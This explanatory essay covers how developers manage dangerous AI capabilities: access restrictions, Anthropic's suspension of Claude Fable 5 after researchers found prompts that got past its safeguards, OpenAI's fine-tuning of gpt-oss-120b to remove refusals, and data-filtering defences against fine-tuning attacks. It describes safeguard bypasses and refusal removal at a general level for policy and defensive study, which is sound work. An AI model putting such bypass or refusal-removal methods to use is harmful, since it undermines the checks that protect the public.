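### When the developer controls access

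The developer of a closed model first has to confirm the finding. Its staff can run the scaffold on the original tasks, verify that the successes are genuine, and check whether other available models do as well with the same scaffold. This may take days, so the developer may want to limit access in the meantime.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort the possible measures into five kinds. The table applies them to the invented scaffold:

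| Measure | Example | Weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Closing accounts, or admitting only approved customers | Attackers can open new accounts, and approval shuts out many honest users |
| Limiting use | Capping prompts per hour | Slows customers' own agents as well as attackers |
| Limiting features | Filtering outputs, or shortening the context window | Filters miss some disguised requests and block some harmless ones |
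| Restricting purposes | Banning high-stakes uses, or limiting tools | A user's own scaffold can still run tools on the user's computer |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model | Every customer loses access |

Capping each account's use is a natural response, because most scaffolds call a model many times. If an attack takes 50 million tokens and each account may use 1 million a day, an attacker with one account needs 50 days. An attacker with 50 accounts might need only one day if the scaffold can divide the work among them. The cap therefore works much better if the developer verifies users' identities.

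O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe a hypothetical case in which a company lets customers send more prompts per hour. The higher limit makes automated agents practical for the first time, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding restrictions before it raises the limit again.

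Retraining the model takes longer and may not remove the ability. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that training a model to avoid dangerous outputs does not directly remove its ability to produce them. Another prompt or scaffold might draw the ability out again, so the developer has to repeat the tests before restoring full access.

All these measures can hurt customers who did nothing wrong. A shutdown can break products that other companies have built on the model, and in some industries people could die as a result. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend preparing for this before release, by putting the right to restrict access in contracts and having customers arrange a fallback. The fallback is often an older model, but the developer should check that the new scaffold doesn't make it dangerous too. A company that acts cautiously may also lose customers to a competitor whose model is just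 as dangerous.

Restrictions can't undo what users have already done. For example, closing a user's account doesn't retrieve a pathogen design they have circulated. The developer also can't control stolen copies of the weights. Cloud companies might help, since most large-scale use of AI runs on their computers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest that these companies verify the identity of some customers, such as new ones renting more than 1,000 chips for three months, but this would miss an attacker who needs only a few chips.

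### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off three days later. The US government had ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

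The dispute was about the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past them. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic already knew that the underlying model could do such work, so the finding did not reveal a new ability.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so this explanation of the order rests largely on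 the company's word.

To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for harmful requests and outputs. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But it also flags harmless programming requests more often. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many tasks went to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody had independently verified those results.

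The case shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a closed model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the suspension the same day. It also shows that a developer with only crude controls may have to cut off more users than an order covers. This order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their draft scores a method of bypassing safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Riegler and colleagues, the draft gives a score of zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time,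 in an equivalent scaffold and without extra expert help.

The same comparison would help with the invented discovery. If a freely available model also scores 55% with the new scaffold, withdrawing the closed model would do little to stop attackers. Both models need to run in the new scaffold, because comparing the closed model's new score with the free model's old one would exaggerate the benefit of withdrawal.

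### When anyone can have a copy

If the developer had released the weights, it could not enforce any of the five measures on people who run their own copies. It could ask hosting sites to remove the model, which would make it harder for new users to find. But people who already had the model could keep and share it, as users did with Meta's LLaMA. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could still add filters or close accounts, but that would mostly affect people who lack the hardware or skill to run the model themselves.

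The remaining options aim to protect possible victims. A researcher who discovers a dangerous scaffold could share it privately with the maintainers of important software, who could use it to find and fix flaws in their code before attackers learn of the scaffold. In the invented case, the scaffold is already public, so attackers and defenders start at the same time. Defenders also have more to do, because they must fix flaws as well as find them, and the Mythos Preview findings left a backlog of unpatched flaws.

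A public warning would at least let likely targets disconnect vulnerable systems or watch them more closely. Biological threats are harder to defend against at short notice because there is no equivalent of a software patch. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more strictly, but vaccines and better disease surveillance would take far longer to put in place.

These measures may reduce the harm, but they don't restore the developer's control. Before releasing weights, a developer therefore has to settle the questions it could revisit later if the model were closed.

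### Testing the worst case before release

In 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before releasing it. Its staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

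They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while solving problems, using existing datasets and new examples of faulty laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. Its hacking scores were below o3's, and neither model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. They estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level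 challenge to solve 75% of them.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

This is much stronger evidence than a test of the version that refuses, because it covers changes that an attacker could make. But it covers new scaffolds less well. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate ones, which divide work among several agents, might do better. The extra methods they tried for hacking, including having the model choose among several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. That doesn't rule out larger gains from methods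 that outsiders might develop later, as they did for GPT-4o.

They also had little training data for some skills and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They probably overstated gpt-oss's danger relative to other open-weight models, because they didn't fine-tune those models in the same way.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in judging a release by how much danger it adds. Each new open-weight model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet a series of such releases could reach High or Critical without any one of them looking like a large step. Developers therefore need to consider the total danger as well as the increase.

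### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker has less to draw out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A gentler version passed some of the suspicious documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

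The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They still resisted learning the kind of text that had been filtered out when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. By contrast, attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit-breaking, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

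The attack was large by the standards of earlier research but very cheap. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least $1 million. The result shows that filtering stops a cheap attack that would defeat other safeguards, but not what a well-funded group could achieve.

A scaffold can supply information the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions along with passages that contained the answers, and the models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit-breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood both fine-tuning and helpful passages. They note that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much. This applies more to looking up a single fact than to a long project, where the model might help by combining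 many sources.

Filtering also works better for removing facts than general skills. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general skills such as coding. A developer can hardly remove all programming from the training data of a model it wants to sell to programmers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that researchers don't yet know which training material leads to which abilities. A developer may therefore fail to filter out an ability it hasn't anticipated, just as testers may fail to test for one.

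Mild filtering of training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without this reduction.

Newer methods may make the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical texts and also periodically trained the model during pre-training to predict such texts poorly. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. However, the model was small, and medical knowledge was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

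Results from specialised models suggest some caution about relying on data filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had wanted to limit. Without a version trained on all the data for comparison, nobody knows how much protection the filter had provided.

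### How much warning the lag behind closed models gives

Supporters of open weights argue that if anyone can study a model, more people can find and fix its problems. Much of the research on elicitation supports this argument. For example, Yue and colleagues needed open weights to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, and Niels Provos needed them for one of his searches for software flaws. Openness also keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

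A second argument is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so society has time to prepare. In 2025 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues put the usual lag at six to twelve months. On AISI's 32-step network attack, the open-weight Kimi K3 slightly outperformed the closed Claude Opus 4.6 five to six months after Opus 4.6 came out. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, defenders might have about half a year before an open-weight model has it too.

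That estimate assumes that the ability will reach the public in a new open-weight model. A better scaffold could bring it out in a model that people have already downloaded. If L is the usual lag in months, and the scaffold appears s months after a closed model first shows the ability, the warning is

W = min(L, s).

If open-weight models trail closed models by six months, but a scaffold brings out an ability in an existing open-weight model two months after a closed model first shows it, defenders get only two months of warning. If the scaffold appears before any closed model has shown the ability, they get no warning.

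The release of a strong closed model may also shorten s. Stronger models can write scaffolds and fine-tuning examples for weaker ones, so an attacker may be able to use the new closed model, within the limits of its safeguards, to improve an old open-weight one.

Better elicitation methods often help weaker or older models less, as with chain-of-thought prompting and large token budgets. Scaffolds have helped open-weight models find software flaws, but no replication of Anthropic's work showed an open-weight model building the hardest exploits that Mythos Preview produced. The lag between closed and open-weight models probably gives more reliable warning of abilities that seem to need a stronger model, such as building these exploits, than of abilities that mainly need better scaffolding.

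Defenders can run dangerous-capability tests on widely used open-weight models whenever a much better scaffold appears. They don't need the developer's permission, and they can fine-tune the models as an attacker would. If an old model crosses a threshold, nobody can recall it, but defenders may learn of the danger before many attackers do.
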